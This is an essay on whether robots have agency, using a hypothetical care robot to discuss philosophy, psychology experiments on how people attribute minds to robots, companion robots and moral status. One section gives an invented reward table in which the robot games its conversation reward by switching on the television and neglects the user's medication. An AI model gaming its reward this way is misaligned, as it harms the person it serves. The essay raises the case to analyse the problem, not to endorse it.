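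Goals raise a similar problem. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, and one could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting that temperature. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of whether ascribing them is useful. Adaptivity depends on what counts as a change. A robot with fixed weights that waits when Ms Ferrer is asleep and speaks when she is awake adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for turning inputs into actions has to change.

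If Abel and colleagues are right, the claim that the robot "really" has agency is incomplete, and so is the claim that it really has none. Both are like saying that a passenger on a train is or isn't moving without saying relative to what. The passenger is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once someone has specified the boundary, the variables, the goals that count and the relevant kind of adaptation, whether the robot meets the conditions is a question of fact. The same argument applies to people.

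Abel and colleagues go further when they call the choices arbitrary. Their examples show that several frames are possible, but not that all are equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues designed their individuality condition to rule out boundaries drawn by observers, and would say that a bacterium's own organisation determines the right frame. They could not say this of a robot, because they think its boundary does depend on observers. Abel and colleagues provide neither a formal proof nor a way to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help.

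For Ms Ferrer's robot, the choice depends partly on why we are asking. An engineer looking for the cause of a missed tablet should include the server. Ms Ferrer's daughter, who is deciding whether to rely on the robot, should care whether its behaviour adapts to her mother's evenings, even if its weights never change.

### Whether it only imitates agents

A sceptic could accept a frame in which the robot meets every condition and still object that it is only imitating agents. If engineers train a robot to copy carers, its behaviour will look purposeful because carers have purposes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of reasoning about language models in *Deflating Deflationism* and call it the "etiological strategy". It uses the causal history of a model, or of its outputs, to undermine inferences from the model's behaviour to the kind of mind it has.

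One version of the objection is that mental states are superfluous because training already explains the behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this holds only if the two explanations compete and the one based on training is better. Often they don't compete. Predicting the word after "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic exercise, so a model might learn to reason by learning to predict text. Similarly, a robot that learns to predict what carers will do may come to represent what they are trying to achieve.

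The explanation based on training is not always better either. It may be simpler, but "the model predicts the next word" fits almost any output, so it predicts very little. "The robot copies carers" has the same weakness, because it fits both a robot that repeats a familiar movement when the pill box is missing and one that goes to look for the box.

A more specific hypothesis is that the robot has learned only which movements go with which scenes. This hypothesis does make predictions, and many of the failures that occurred when experimenters moved the objects support it. But copying more varied demonstrations worked much better, so those failures don't count against copying in general.

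A robot that fails a task may still have the ability the task requires. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular task. π0.5 followed new instructions better once the old target was gone, which showed a competence that the familiar object had kept it from using.

In a second version, the wrong history rules out any mental explanation of a system's behaviour. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models cannot understand language because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may still learn to represent people's states of mind, and that it is often unclear which history a mental capacity requires.

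The first half of that answer is less helpful for a purely cloned robot, which clearly lacks the history of learning from consequences that Butlin requires. The case then depends on whether he is right to require it. He argues for the requirement, and a general warning about unproven requirements doesn't refute his argument. The objection that a robot only imitates is much weaker if the robot has learned from its own attempts.

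A common argument against attributing agency to language models is that they have no bodies. This argument doesn't apply to robots, although Barandiaran and colleagues would still object that a robot's body doesn't maintain itself.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models as a starting point that evidence can overturn, and they are much more cautious about ascribing consciousness. Dung gives such ascriptions less weight, because superficial features such as appearance influence them. His caution seems right for robots in particular, since a manufacturer can add a face without changing the robot's policy.

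They also concede that the etiological strategy sometimes works. If a model was trained on people's descriptions of their experiences, that training can plausibly explain why it produces similar descriptions, even if it has no experiences of its own. Suppose Ms Ferrer's robot finds her on the bathroom floor, says "I was worried about you" and rings her daughter. Its training on human conversation is enough to explain why it said that. To find out whether it was also just copying people when it made the call, we would have to see what it does when the daughter doesn't answer.

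## What leads people to attribute agency to robots

A robot that says "I was worried about you" may well seem to Ms Ferrer to care about her, before anyone has tested whether it was only copying people. Psychologists can study why people attribute agency to a robot without settling whether it has any. They show people a robot, vary what it does or what they say about it, and ask what it intends, what it can do and whether it deserves credit. Most of the robots in the experiments below followed a script or had a person operating them, but many people still attributed goals and thoughts to them.

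### Shapes, photographs and a burnt cake

An object can look purposeful without a face or a voice. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported that people describe the movements of simple circles and triangles as intentional, more or less human actions. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) cite this work in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* to support the idea that people will treat anything as an agent if it moves in the right way, whatever it looks like. They also mention evidence that resemblance to humans matters. When people watched mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs, the same brain areas responded each time, but more weakly to animals less like us.

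Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students eight kitchen scenes, each with a short caption about a character called Ellis. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The behaviours included mopping the floor, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot.

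The averages did not show some differences between the person and the robot. Students rated good behaviour as slightly more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00), but three of the four bad behaviours as more intentional in the robot. They also thought the robot had much less control over lying than the person did. In five of the eight scenes, they found personality a less plausible explanation for the robot's behaviour than for the person's, though this may only mean they hesitated to say a robot has a personality.

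The near-identical averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the students never saw the robot do anything and some captions already stated its mental state, as in "Ellis is happy to be in the kitchen". A student who went along with the story could rate the robot's happiness much as a reader judges the mood of a comic character. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that people might ascribe intentions to the robot and still be reluctant to say that it takes an interest in "fantastic cake".

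In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked people to weigh mechanical against mental explanations of a robot's behaviour. They staged 34 scenes in which the humanoid robot iCub grasped something, pointed, looked or moved its head, and showed each scene in three photographs. Below each scene, one sentence explained the behaviour mechanically, for instance by the calibration of motors, and another explained it by a mental state such as surprise. These explanations correspond to Dennett's design and intentional stances. The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, moved a slider between the two sentences, and their average score was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

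Marchesi and colleagues found that this average was clearly above 0, but that test is easy to pass, because no answer can fall below 0 and even a few mental explanations will raise the average. The variation is more informative. Averages for single scenes ran from 10 to 78. Among the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, answers tended to lie towards one end of the slider or the other, and 62 people leaned towards mechanical explanations and 27 towards mental ones. So the same robot with the same facial expression could attract mechanical explanations in one scene and mental ones in another, and people differed in which kind they favoured.

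People seem more inclined to attribute agency to a robot when it is shown with someone. Averaging the scores that Marchesi and colleagues list for each scene gives about 50 for the 13 scenes with a person in them and 35 for the other 21. They report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they based this on an analysis of which answers vary together, which can miss a difference in averages. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, later gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that measured the tendency most consistently. These fell into two groups. Scenes in which iCub interacts with someone averaged 50.78, and those in which it is alone averaged 30.62.

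Each scene has its own pair of sentences, so differences in how tempting the wording is may account for part of that gap. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make a comparison version with a human actor, but people found it very strange to explain a person's behaviour in mechanical terms. A score of 41 is evidence that people sometimes prefer mental explanations of iCub's behaviour, but without that comparison we can't tell how close it is to the score a human actor would get.

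### A robot that laughs at the film

Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes a 2022 experiment by Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and their colleagues. Each participant joined the robot iCub in a room to watch three two-minute clips of animals. In the humanlike version, iCub introduced itself, asked the participant's name, kept eye contact, laughed at funny moments and behaved as if awed by beautiful ones. In the machinelike version, the researchers disabled the cameras in iCub's eyes, and the robot ignored the participant and beeped like a parking sensor.

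Participants took the picture test before and after the clips. In one scene, iCub chooses a tool from a table, and the possible explanations include that it "grasped the closest object" or "was fascinated by tool use". People who had met the humanlike version became more likely to choose mental explanations like the second, while those who had met the machinelike version stayed with mechanical ones.

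iCub has some capacity to learn, according to the researchers, but programmers wrote both versions, and the difference between them came from their programs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot's behaviour can increase the agency people attribute to it without learning. It does not show which behaviour was responsible, because the greeting, the eye contact and the laughter all changed together. The article's headline also overstates what the test shows, because someone can choose the sentence about fascination without believing that iCub has a mind, just as viewers can say that Donald Duck is angry without believing that he has one.

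A second comparison used a smaller contrast. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) filmed NAO, a small humanoid robot, and a person playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one pole to another. Both versions of the robot spoke, pointed and commented on the moves. The social version also waved, nodded, looked back and forth between the player and the game, said "we", varied its phrases and said it enjoyed the game very much. The other version looked only at the game and told the player they were the 27th person to play it.

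Online participants watched one version and rated the robot's mental capacities from 1 ("not capable at all") to 5 ("extremely capable"). The social robot averaged 2.39 and the other 1.79. The effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.82. That is large by the usual conventions, although both averages are in the lower half of the scale. One reason for caution is that 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check, which left 62 in the analysis.

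Wagging, waving and laughing could all be rules in a behaviour tree. If Ms Ferrer's daughter wanted the timed reminder to seem more like an agent, a programmer could make it say her mother's name, look up and sound pleased. It would still announce the tablet when her mother wasn't in her chair.

### What people hear about who is in control

Other experiments keep the robot's behaviour the same and vary what people are told about its source. Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, had 80 adults watch the same four-minute film, in which a humanoid robot called Robovie helped a man called Matt to design a Zen rock garden by showing him pictures and encouraging him. Before the film, everyone saw a photograph of a hidden room with equipment for an experimenter. Half the participants read that the experimenter was only looking after the recording while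 Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own. The others read that the experimenter was controlling Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact. Robovie actually had a hidden operator, so the description of it acting on its own was false.

Participants then rated seven abilities, including thinking, remembering and telling right from wrong, from 0 to 6. Robovie averaged 2.95 with the first description and 1.38 with the second:

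d = (2.95 − 1.38) / 1.45 ≈ 1.08

Of the seven abilities, ratings differed most for "making plans and working toward a goal", at 3.88 against 1.50. This ability is also the closest to agency, in the sense of the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Matt scored about 5.1 with either description, so even a robot that supposedly ran itself was rated well below a person.

Gary also asked how much credit each party deserved for coming up with ideas for the garden, again from 0 to 6.

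| Credit for ideas | "Robovie acts on its own" | "The experimenter controls Robovie" |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 3.98 | 2.75 |

Gary's participants gave both the robot and its programmer more credit when the robot acted on its own. The programmer's higher score is surprising, because one might expect people to credit the programmer less when the robot does more by itself. Gary suggests that participants realised somebody must have made the robot capable of acting on its own. They therefore saw no conflict between being an agent of some sort and owing one's abilities to a programmer, which is the conflict that Dretske and Räz built their accounts on.

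Gary found that ratings of agency statistically accounted for the effect of the description on how much credit participants gave Robovie. But participants gave both kinds of rating in the same sitting, so this does not show that seeing Robovie as an agent made them credit it. A further study with 240 adults varied the source of speech, movement and gaze separately, and of the three, speech raised attributed agency. In another, with 48 adults, people said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness, so they seem to have distinguished between being treated unfairly and minding it.

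Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a similar but much larger experiment, in which 394 people took an online quiz with the robot Pepper. Pepper asked ten deliberately hard questions, such as "How big are sand grains?", and commented on the person's performance after every two answers. Some participants heard only praise, while others heard remarks such as "I am impressed by how bad you are at this."

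The researchers told half of the participants that Pepper created its feedback itself and decided freely what to say. They told the rest that a programmer had specified the feedback in advance and that Pepper had no choice. All of the participants watched recorded videos, although a loading screen with the words "establishing connection" suggested a live conversation. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

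| Rating of Pepper | "Autonomous" feedback | "Pre-programmed" feedback | Share of variation (ηp²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.43 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Responsibility for the feedback | 1.97 | 1.48 | 0.09 |
| Competence | 3.07 | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in people's ratings the description explains. For a comparison of two groups, one can calculate it from the test statistic F and the remaining degrees of freedom, here 392:

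ηp² = F / (F + 392)

For agency, F was 56.60, which gives 56.60 / 448.60, or about 13%. The description therefore explains about 13% of the differences between people's ratings of agency, which is substantial for a few sentences of text, but only 1% of the differences in competence ratings. Even the "autonomous" robot scored below the midpoint of 3 on agency and responsibility. Participants mostly disagreed that it was in control, and they held the programmers responsible.

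The effect on agency may also be partly circular. One statement on the agency scale was "Pepper is in full control of what it does." Someone who has just read that Pepper decides freely can agree with this by repeating what they read. This is less of a problem for Gary's questions about memory and planning, because the descriptions of Robovie mentioned neither.

People rated Pepper's agency almost the same whether it gave praise (an average of 2.20) or insults (2.14). They found it much more sociable when it gave praise (3.88 against 2.27), and they judged the insulting robot no less harshly when a programmer had written the insults. Horstmann and Krämer compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a classic example, readers believed that an essay expressed its writer's real opinion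 even though a coin toss had decided which side the writer took.

The comparison is suggestive, but the sociability questions were about whether Pepper was, for example, rude or polite, and people can call a recorded message rude without thinking that the loudspeaker meant it. The participants also held mainly the programmers responsible for the feedback, which would be unlikely if they had overlooked the circumstances.

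The same question will come up when Ms Ferrer misses a tablet. Horstmann and Krämer cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a highly autonomous robot more for errors but did not give it more credit for successes. Gary's participants, however, gave the self-directed robot more credit. The tasks were different, and people who take part in a task have a reason to keep the credit for themselves, which those watching Matt on film did not have.

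### When a hidden person makes the robot seem more human

Crowell, Deska and colleagues reported a contrary result in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2019). They told 99 students either that a robot had artificial intelligence and could act fully autonomously, or that a person was controlling it from another room. The students then watched a video of about three and a half minutes in which a robot showed what it could do and chatted with someone about college football. Half saw NAO, which is less than two feet tall, and half saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with grippers and a much less human shape. Both robots had the same script and voice.

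Afterwards, the students marked each adjective on a list as true or false of the robot. They ascribed more humanlike social qualities to the robot if they believed a person was controlling it (F = 5.30, p = 0.02). By the formula above, with 91 residual degrees of freedom, this belief explained about 5.5% of the variation. On another measure, they ascribed more humanlike behavioural traits to PeopleBot than to NAO. Crowell and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases. They suggest that the students were describing the person behind the remote-controlled robot, and that NAO's size made it look like a toy.

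That explanation would reconcile the result with Gary's. Gary asked separately about the hidden experimenter, so participants who thought a person was doing the work could credit that person. Crowell and colleagues asked for adjectives about the robot alone, so a student who thought the conversation was friendly because of the person behind it could express this only by calling the robot friendly. The two experiments also measured different things, and a robot controlled by a person can be charming without making plans. Since Crowell and colleagues used several measures and this difference was modest, it could also be due to chance and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

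The experiments with Robovie and Pepper are better evidence about attributed agency in the narrower sense. They suggest that people attribute more agency to a robot when they believe nobody else is deciding what it does.

### "Autonomous" does not mean "learned"

None of these experiments tested whether people see agency in robots because they learn. Gary and Crowell compared a robot that runs by itself with one under remote control, so the two differed in who was in charge at the moment. Horstmann and Krämer compared a robot that chooses its words with one that plays back words a programmer wrote. They told both groups that Pepper had been "trained to be a tutor", so training could not explain the difference between the groups.

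Ms Ferrer's timed reminder is autonomous in Gary's sense because it speaks at eight without anyone operating it. Her hand-coded planner, which also works out its own steps, is too. A trained robot's policy would still be learned even if her daughter could stop the robot and steer it round the furniture from a control panel.

The robots that participants judged had not learned the relevant behaviour either.

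| Experiment | What participants saw | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Thellman and colleagues | Photographs of a humanoid robot | Researchers staged the scenes and wrote the captions |
| Marchesi and colleagues | Photographs of iCub | Researchers staged the scenes and digitally edited some |
| iCub and the animal clips, in Live Science | iCub in the same room | Programmers wrote both versions |
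| Gary | A film of Robovie | A hidden person operated the robot |
| Horstmann and Krämer | Videos of Pepper | A fixed script |
| Crowell and colleagues | Videos of NAO or PeopleBot | One script for both robots |
| Wallkötter and colleagues | A picture, a video or the NAO robot itself | Hand-written search, with scripted speech and gestures |

NAO is the most interesting case because it actually worked out what to do. Its camera detected which disks were on which pole, and its program searched all the positions it could reach in one move, then in two moves, and so on, skipping any it had already checked. This method always finds the shortest solution. NAO could not pick up the disks, so it told its partner where to put them. Like Ms Ferrer's planner, it had a goal and a search but no training.

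An experiment on learning would have to hold everything else fixed. Participants could all watch the same film of a robot that waits for Ms Ferrer to wake before it mentions the tablet. Researchers would tell all of them that the robot operates without human control, then tell half that a programmer had written a rule for sleeping people and the other half that the robot had learned to wait through practice. If either description said that the robot "decides freely" or "has no choice", the result would be open to the same objection as the Pepper result.

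It is hard to predict what such an experiment would find. People might agree with Räz that waiting is more the robot's own behaviour if the robot has learned it. Or they might see no difference between a robot trained by a company and one programmed by a company. Gary's result for the programmer suggests that many people don't count it against a robot that it is the product of someone else's work.

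Learning could also lead people to attribute more agency to a robot indirectly, by changing what the robot does. Crowell and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and others that we see human qualities in animals and machines more when we want company, when we need to understand or control something, and when its looks or movements bring our knowledge of people to mind. In one experiment on the need to understand or control, people watched a film of two dogs and ascribed more human qualities to the less predictable one.

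On this theory, a trained robot that waits on Monday and uses its screen on Tuesday should seem more like an agent to Ms Ferrer than a reminder that speaks at eight every evening, because she has more behaviour to explain. But a fault could have the same effect. If a loose wire made the timed reminder speak at odd hours, she might start to wonder what it was thinking. The theory also implies that someone who lives alone and wants company will tend to see more agency in any robot she has, so her impression is a poor guide to what the robot is.

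### From the screen to the room

Almost all of these results come from pictures, films or online quizzes, but Wallkötter and colleagues also tested theirs in person. They had first shown 77 people online a picture of NAO with a description that suggested either a lot of mind or very little. The description affected how much mind people saw in the robot (d = 0.76), and the effect was similar in size to that of social behaviour in the filmed puzzle game. When they varied both the description and the behaviour for people who played the puzzle game with the robot in person, neither effect appeared.

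They tentatively suggest that mind perception is harder to influence face to face. An online participant sees only a small part of an interaction, chosen to show the feature the researchers are varying. A participant in the room also hears the motors, waits for the robot to respond and notices whether it recognises the disks. By comparison, an introductory paragraph, or whether the robot says "we" or speaks in the third person, may have little influence.

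The live iCub experiment did find an effect, which suggests that behaviour can still matter when the robot is in the room. Its two versions differed much more than the two versions of NAO did. One iCub laughed at the animals with its companion and the other beeped and ignored them, whereas both versions of NAO talked to their partners and played the puzzle well. Perhaps only large differences in behaviour still have an effect when people meet the robot in person rather than on a screen, but two experiments with different robots, tasks and questionnaires can't establish that.

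The results also come from brief encounters. Crowell's students saw a robot for less than four minutes, and people spent about nine minutes with Pepper. In an earlier study by Gary, 24 adults designed a rock garden with Robovie themselves, for about half an hour on average. Afterwards, 20 of them said that its name should be on any award for the design, and 21 said that it would be wrong to present the ideas without mentioning it. However, the study had no comparison group, and university students may just have been following the rule of citing sources. Ms Ferrer would have her robot for years, so she could come to attribute more agency to it as it fitted in with her evenings, or less as she learned its routines.

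None of the robots ran on a language model. Pepper's feedback had to be vague enough to suit any answer, and many participants found its praise unconvincing because they knew they had done badly. A robot that could discuss the particular answer would not reveal its scripting in this way. Since speech mattered most in Gary's comparison, open-ended conversation might increase attributed agency, but experiments with scripted robots can't show by how much.

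### What the scales measure

Researchers measure attributed agency with several instruments, which ask quite different things.

| Measure | Example of what people judge | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Picture test for iCub | Whether a mechanical or a mental sentence explains the scene better | 0 to 100 |
| Gary's agency scale | How capable the robot is of planning and working towards a goal | 0 to 6 |
| Adapted Sense of Agency Scale (Pepper) | Whether the robot is in full control of what it does | 1 to 5 |
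| Mind perception questionnaire (NAO) | How capable the robot is of acting and of feeling | 1 to 5 |
| Agency part of a robot evaluation scale | Whether "self-reliant" describes the robot | 1 to 7 |
| Adjective checklist | Whether words for social and other qualities are true of the robot | True or false |

Spatola and colleagues checked how far two of these measures agree. People who preferred mental explanations in the picture test also tended to rate iCub higher on traits such as self-reliance, with correlations of 0.39 for the social scenes and 0.41 for the solitary ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share only about 16% of their variation, so someone's answer on one is a poor guide to their answer on the other. The picture test correlated about as well with ratings of how sociable iCub seemed (0.35 and 0.44), so it may partly measure how much people like the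 robot.

Spatola and colleagues argue that people who enjoy hard thinking should be less inclined to explain a robot's behaviour by mental states, because they will make the effort to find a more accurate mechanical explanation. That reasoning doesn't easily explain the data from their own test, in which such people were slightly more inclined to explain it by mental states.

The questionnaire for NAO covers the ability both to act and to feel, and Wallkötter and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. A higher score could mean that people thought the robot was better at planning, more capable of feeling pain, or both. Planning and feeling pain are separate matters for Ms Ferrer's robot, because minimal agency doesn't require feelings.

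Answers also depend heavily on the choices offered. Thellman and Ziemke describe an experiment in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the location. People preferred "identified", which avoids mental language. If the researchers had asked only how far the robot "knew" where the box was, the same people might have given it a fairly high score. This could help to explain why the kitchen robot, whose actions were captioned in mental terms, scored as high as a person, while iCub, for which people were also offered a mechanical description, scored below the middle of the scale.

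In 2026 Datteri raised the more basic objection that studies of this kind measure whether people ascribe mental states to a robot, not whether they ascribe rationality to it. Dennett's intentional stance starts from the assumption that the system is rational, but a person can ascribe a mental state without assuming that. If her robot keeps bumping into the table, Ms Ferrer might say it is in a bad mood tonight. This mental explanation would push the slider towards 100, but it treats the robot as less rational than usual and does not help her predict what it will do next.

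The objection is strongest against the claim that the picture test shows people adopting the intentional stance. It matters less to Gary's finding, because the ability to plan and work towards a goal is at least close to what Dennett means by rationality. But participants rated that ability in general and were not asked to use it to predict anything.

A better test would ask for a prediction that depends on the robot being rational. Suppose an observer sees the robot head for the kitchen to get the pill box and find the hall door shut, while the way through the living room is open. An observer who treats it as a rational agent with that goal will expect it to turn round and go through the living room, but one who only thinks it looks eager has no particular reason to expect the detour.

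## Companion robots and what follows from calling them agents

Some companion robots on sale learn from their owners, unlike most robots in the experiments on attributed agency. At the end of June 2026, a Chinese company unveiled a full-size humanlike robot for emotional companionship. It received more than 13,000 orders before the launch event ended, according to *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), a report in 法治日报 (Legal Daily).

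### What three companion robots learn

Care homes use Paro, a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal, mainly with people who have dementia. Two of its developers, Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata, described its software in *Living with Seal Robots* (2007). A network of states, much like a finite-state machine, selects from a stock of poses and movements according to a daily rhythm and internal levels that the developers name after emotions. These levels rise with stimulation and fade with time. Paro also gradually learns to do more of what its owner rewards, because the program gives stroking a positive value and hitting a negative one, and attaches these values to what Paro was doing at the time.

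Paro therefore learns which of its ready-made movements people like. This is close to the bandit problems that Butlin excludes from agency. Paro would be a better candidate for agency if it learned to raise its head because this brings people closer, where they tend to stroke it. Nothing in Wada and Shibata's description suggests that it learns this way.

An Australian trial that Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017 helps to separate the effects of what Paro does from those of how it looks. It compared Paro, a switched-off Paro and usual care among 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. People talked to the working robot and looked at it more than the switched-off one, but it was no better at reducing agitation. The trial can't show whether Paro's learning made any difference, because the switched-off robot didn't move either.

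Sony launched the current generation of its robot dog, aibo, in 2018. Sony says that aibo recognises its owners' faces, notices praise, smiles and petting, and develops its own character from these experiences, partly using Sony's servers. The product descriptions do not explain how these signals change aibo's behaviour. The mechanism could be a system like Paro's, a set of counters that unlock ready-made tricks, or a network that learns new movements. An owner might see much the same behaviour in all three cases.

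ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot for older people. It has a screen and a lamp-like head that turns and nods. It starts conversations, suggests activities and gives medication reminders. In 2024, the company announced a version that uses generative AI for open conversation, controlled by software it calls a "relationship orchestration engine". In its announcements, the company says that ElliQ adapts to the user, but not how the software chooses what to bring up or what result it is meant to maximise.

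| Robot | Scripted | Adapts to the user | Comes from a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro, as described in 2007 | Poses, movements, daily rhythm, reactions to noise | Which movements it favours | Nothing described |
| aibo, 2018 model | Not fully disclosed; probably a stock of movements and tricks | Faces it knows and behaviour that praise encourages; the rule is undisclosed | Image recognition |
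| ElliQ, since 2024 | Not fully disclosed; probably reminders and planned activities | What it brings up and when; the method is undisclosed | Language for open conversation |

"It learns" therefore means something different for each robot. Of these parts, ElliQ's language model probably does the most to make a robot seem like a person, but it learned to produce language before it was installed in anyone's home. Paro learns from its own owner, but this only changes how often it makes movements that engineers designed. Neither kind of learning by itself amounts to the goal-level behaviour of the trained robot in Ms Ferrer's flat.

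### Whose goals the learning serves

Suppose Ms Ferrer's robot learned from strokes, as Paro does. She strokes it when it tells her a joke and pushes it away when it mentions her tablet. It would gradually tell more jokes and stop mentioning the tablet. The robot would be learning to do what she enjoys in the moment, but she also wants to stay well, and she may have bought it because she knows she forgets her tablet.

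The company has goals too. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, reviewed 22 studies of humanlike conversational systems. They point out that companies may have an incentive to make a system humanlike because this keeps people using it, while any harm falls on users and institutions. The review covers conversational software and does not require it to have a body, but a robot with a monthly subscription would create the same incentive.

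Usage figures can't show whose goals a robot serves. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging reported that people who had received an ElliQ interacted with it more than 30 times a day. They may have found it useful, but ElliQ also starts conversations, so it presumably prompted some of those interactions itself.

The goals can differ even if the company includes the tablet in the reward. For example, the company might give the robot 10 points when Ms Ferrer takes her tablet and 1 point for every minute of conversation. The robot has three options at eight o'clock (the figures are invented).

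| What the robot does | Expected points for the tablet | Points for conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her at once; she goes back to her book after two minutes | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Tells stories for forty minutes, then reminds her when she is tired | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Turns on the television, which its microphone mistakes for conversation for an hour | 0 | 60 | 60 |

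The first option is best for Ms Ferrer, and the second is best for a company that wants her to use the robot for longer. Training would favour the third, which helps neither of them. If a robot's goal is whatever its training rewarded, as Butlin's account implies, then turning on the television serves the robot's own goal. But "own" doesn't mean much here, because nothing in the example suggests that the robot would mind losing the points if an engineer corrected the microphone fault.

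The engineer could also remove the points for conversation, which would bring the robot's goal closer to Ms Ferrer's. That is a business decision for the company. More efficient learning would only make the robot better at pursuing the wrong reward.

### What calling something a companion does

Makers choose what to call their products as well as what to reward. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing a language model as a companion changes the mental capacities people ascribe to it. The experiments did not cover robots.

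In November 2024, Chen and colleagues assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. One group watched no video. The others watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator, but differed in one section, which was based on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained what they are good for, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions.

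Participants then rated 40 capacities from 1 to 7. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive", such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", which also includes having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| "Physiological", such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

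The effect was about half a point for the cognitive and emotional groups, with no reliable difference for the physiological group. It remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which suggests that people were not only repeating what they had heard. The label "emotional" is slightly misleading, because the statistical analysis put intentions, beliefs and free will in that group. These are closer to agency than to emotion, and people rated them low even after the companion video.

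A second experiment in August 2025, with 604 people and ten of the capacities, found the same effect. This time participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

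People can therefore ascribe more of a mind to a system without trusting it more. In the first experiment, those who saw the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). A maker who calls Ms Ferrer's robot a companion might lead her to think that it has intentions without making her any more likely to believe what it tells her about her tablets. But that is a guess, because it extends a finding about language models to robots, and the effect of a single short video to years of living together. Using Theta already weakened the effect somewhat: people who had seen the companion video rated cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they had done the questions first and 5.83 if they hadn't.

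### From agency to moral status

Suppose Ms Ferrer's daughter wants to erase the robot's memory and give the robot to a cousin. She would wrong her mother by doing this without asking. Whether she could also wrong the robot depends on whether it has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. One argument that every agent has moral status is that agents have goals, which someone can frustrate.

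According to Dung, the dominant view is instead that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy, pain and fear. On this view, if the robot feels nothing, erasing its memory cannot be bad for it, however skilfully it pursued its goal. Dung notes that most philosophers accept that sentience is sufficient for moral status, but fewer agree that it is necessary. Several philosophers are sympathetic to the idea that some form of agency could be enough without consciousness.

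Dung uses the five dimensions of agency to ask what such a view would have to claim, without taking a side. Without minimal goal-directedness, a system seeks and avoids nothing, so it has no interests that agency could ground. Yet having goals in this sense isn't enough, because the goals may not matter to the system. Planning adds interests in the more distant future, which could help explain why it is bad to kill a being that has plans, but it doesn't explain why those interests matter morally. Dung finds a more promising answer in the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, since a being that does so thereby cares about them.

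That last proposal would exclude the learned home robot, because nothing shows that it reflects on its reasons. The robot is a serious candidate for minimal agency, but minimal agency does not show that it has feelings or that it reflects. Inferring moral status from its agency therefore also requires evidence of feelings on the sentience view, or of reflection on the reflective view.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being we agree has moral status, we should give it the same status. We can apply this test without knowing whether the robot has an inner life. Danaher argues that we never observe another being's pain or pleasure directly, so we have to rely on its behaviour. He also thinks the standard may not be very high, so robots could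 meet it soon. On this view, if aibo behaved like a dog in all the ways that make us care about dogs, we would owe it what we owe a dog.

In the same year, Jilles Smids objected that we don't infer a mind from behaviour alone. We look for the best explanation of the behaviour, and what we know about a robot's design is part of the evidence. When a dog yelps after someone steps on its paw, pain is a good explanation, partly because dogs have nerves and an evolutionary history like ours. If a robot dog yelps because a programmer wrote "if someone presses the paw, play the yelp", the rule already explains the sound.

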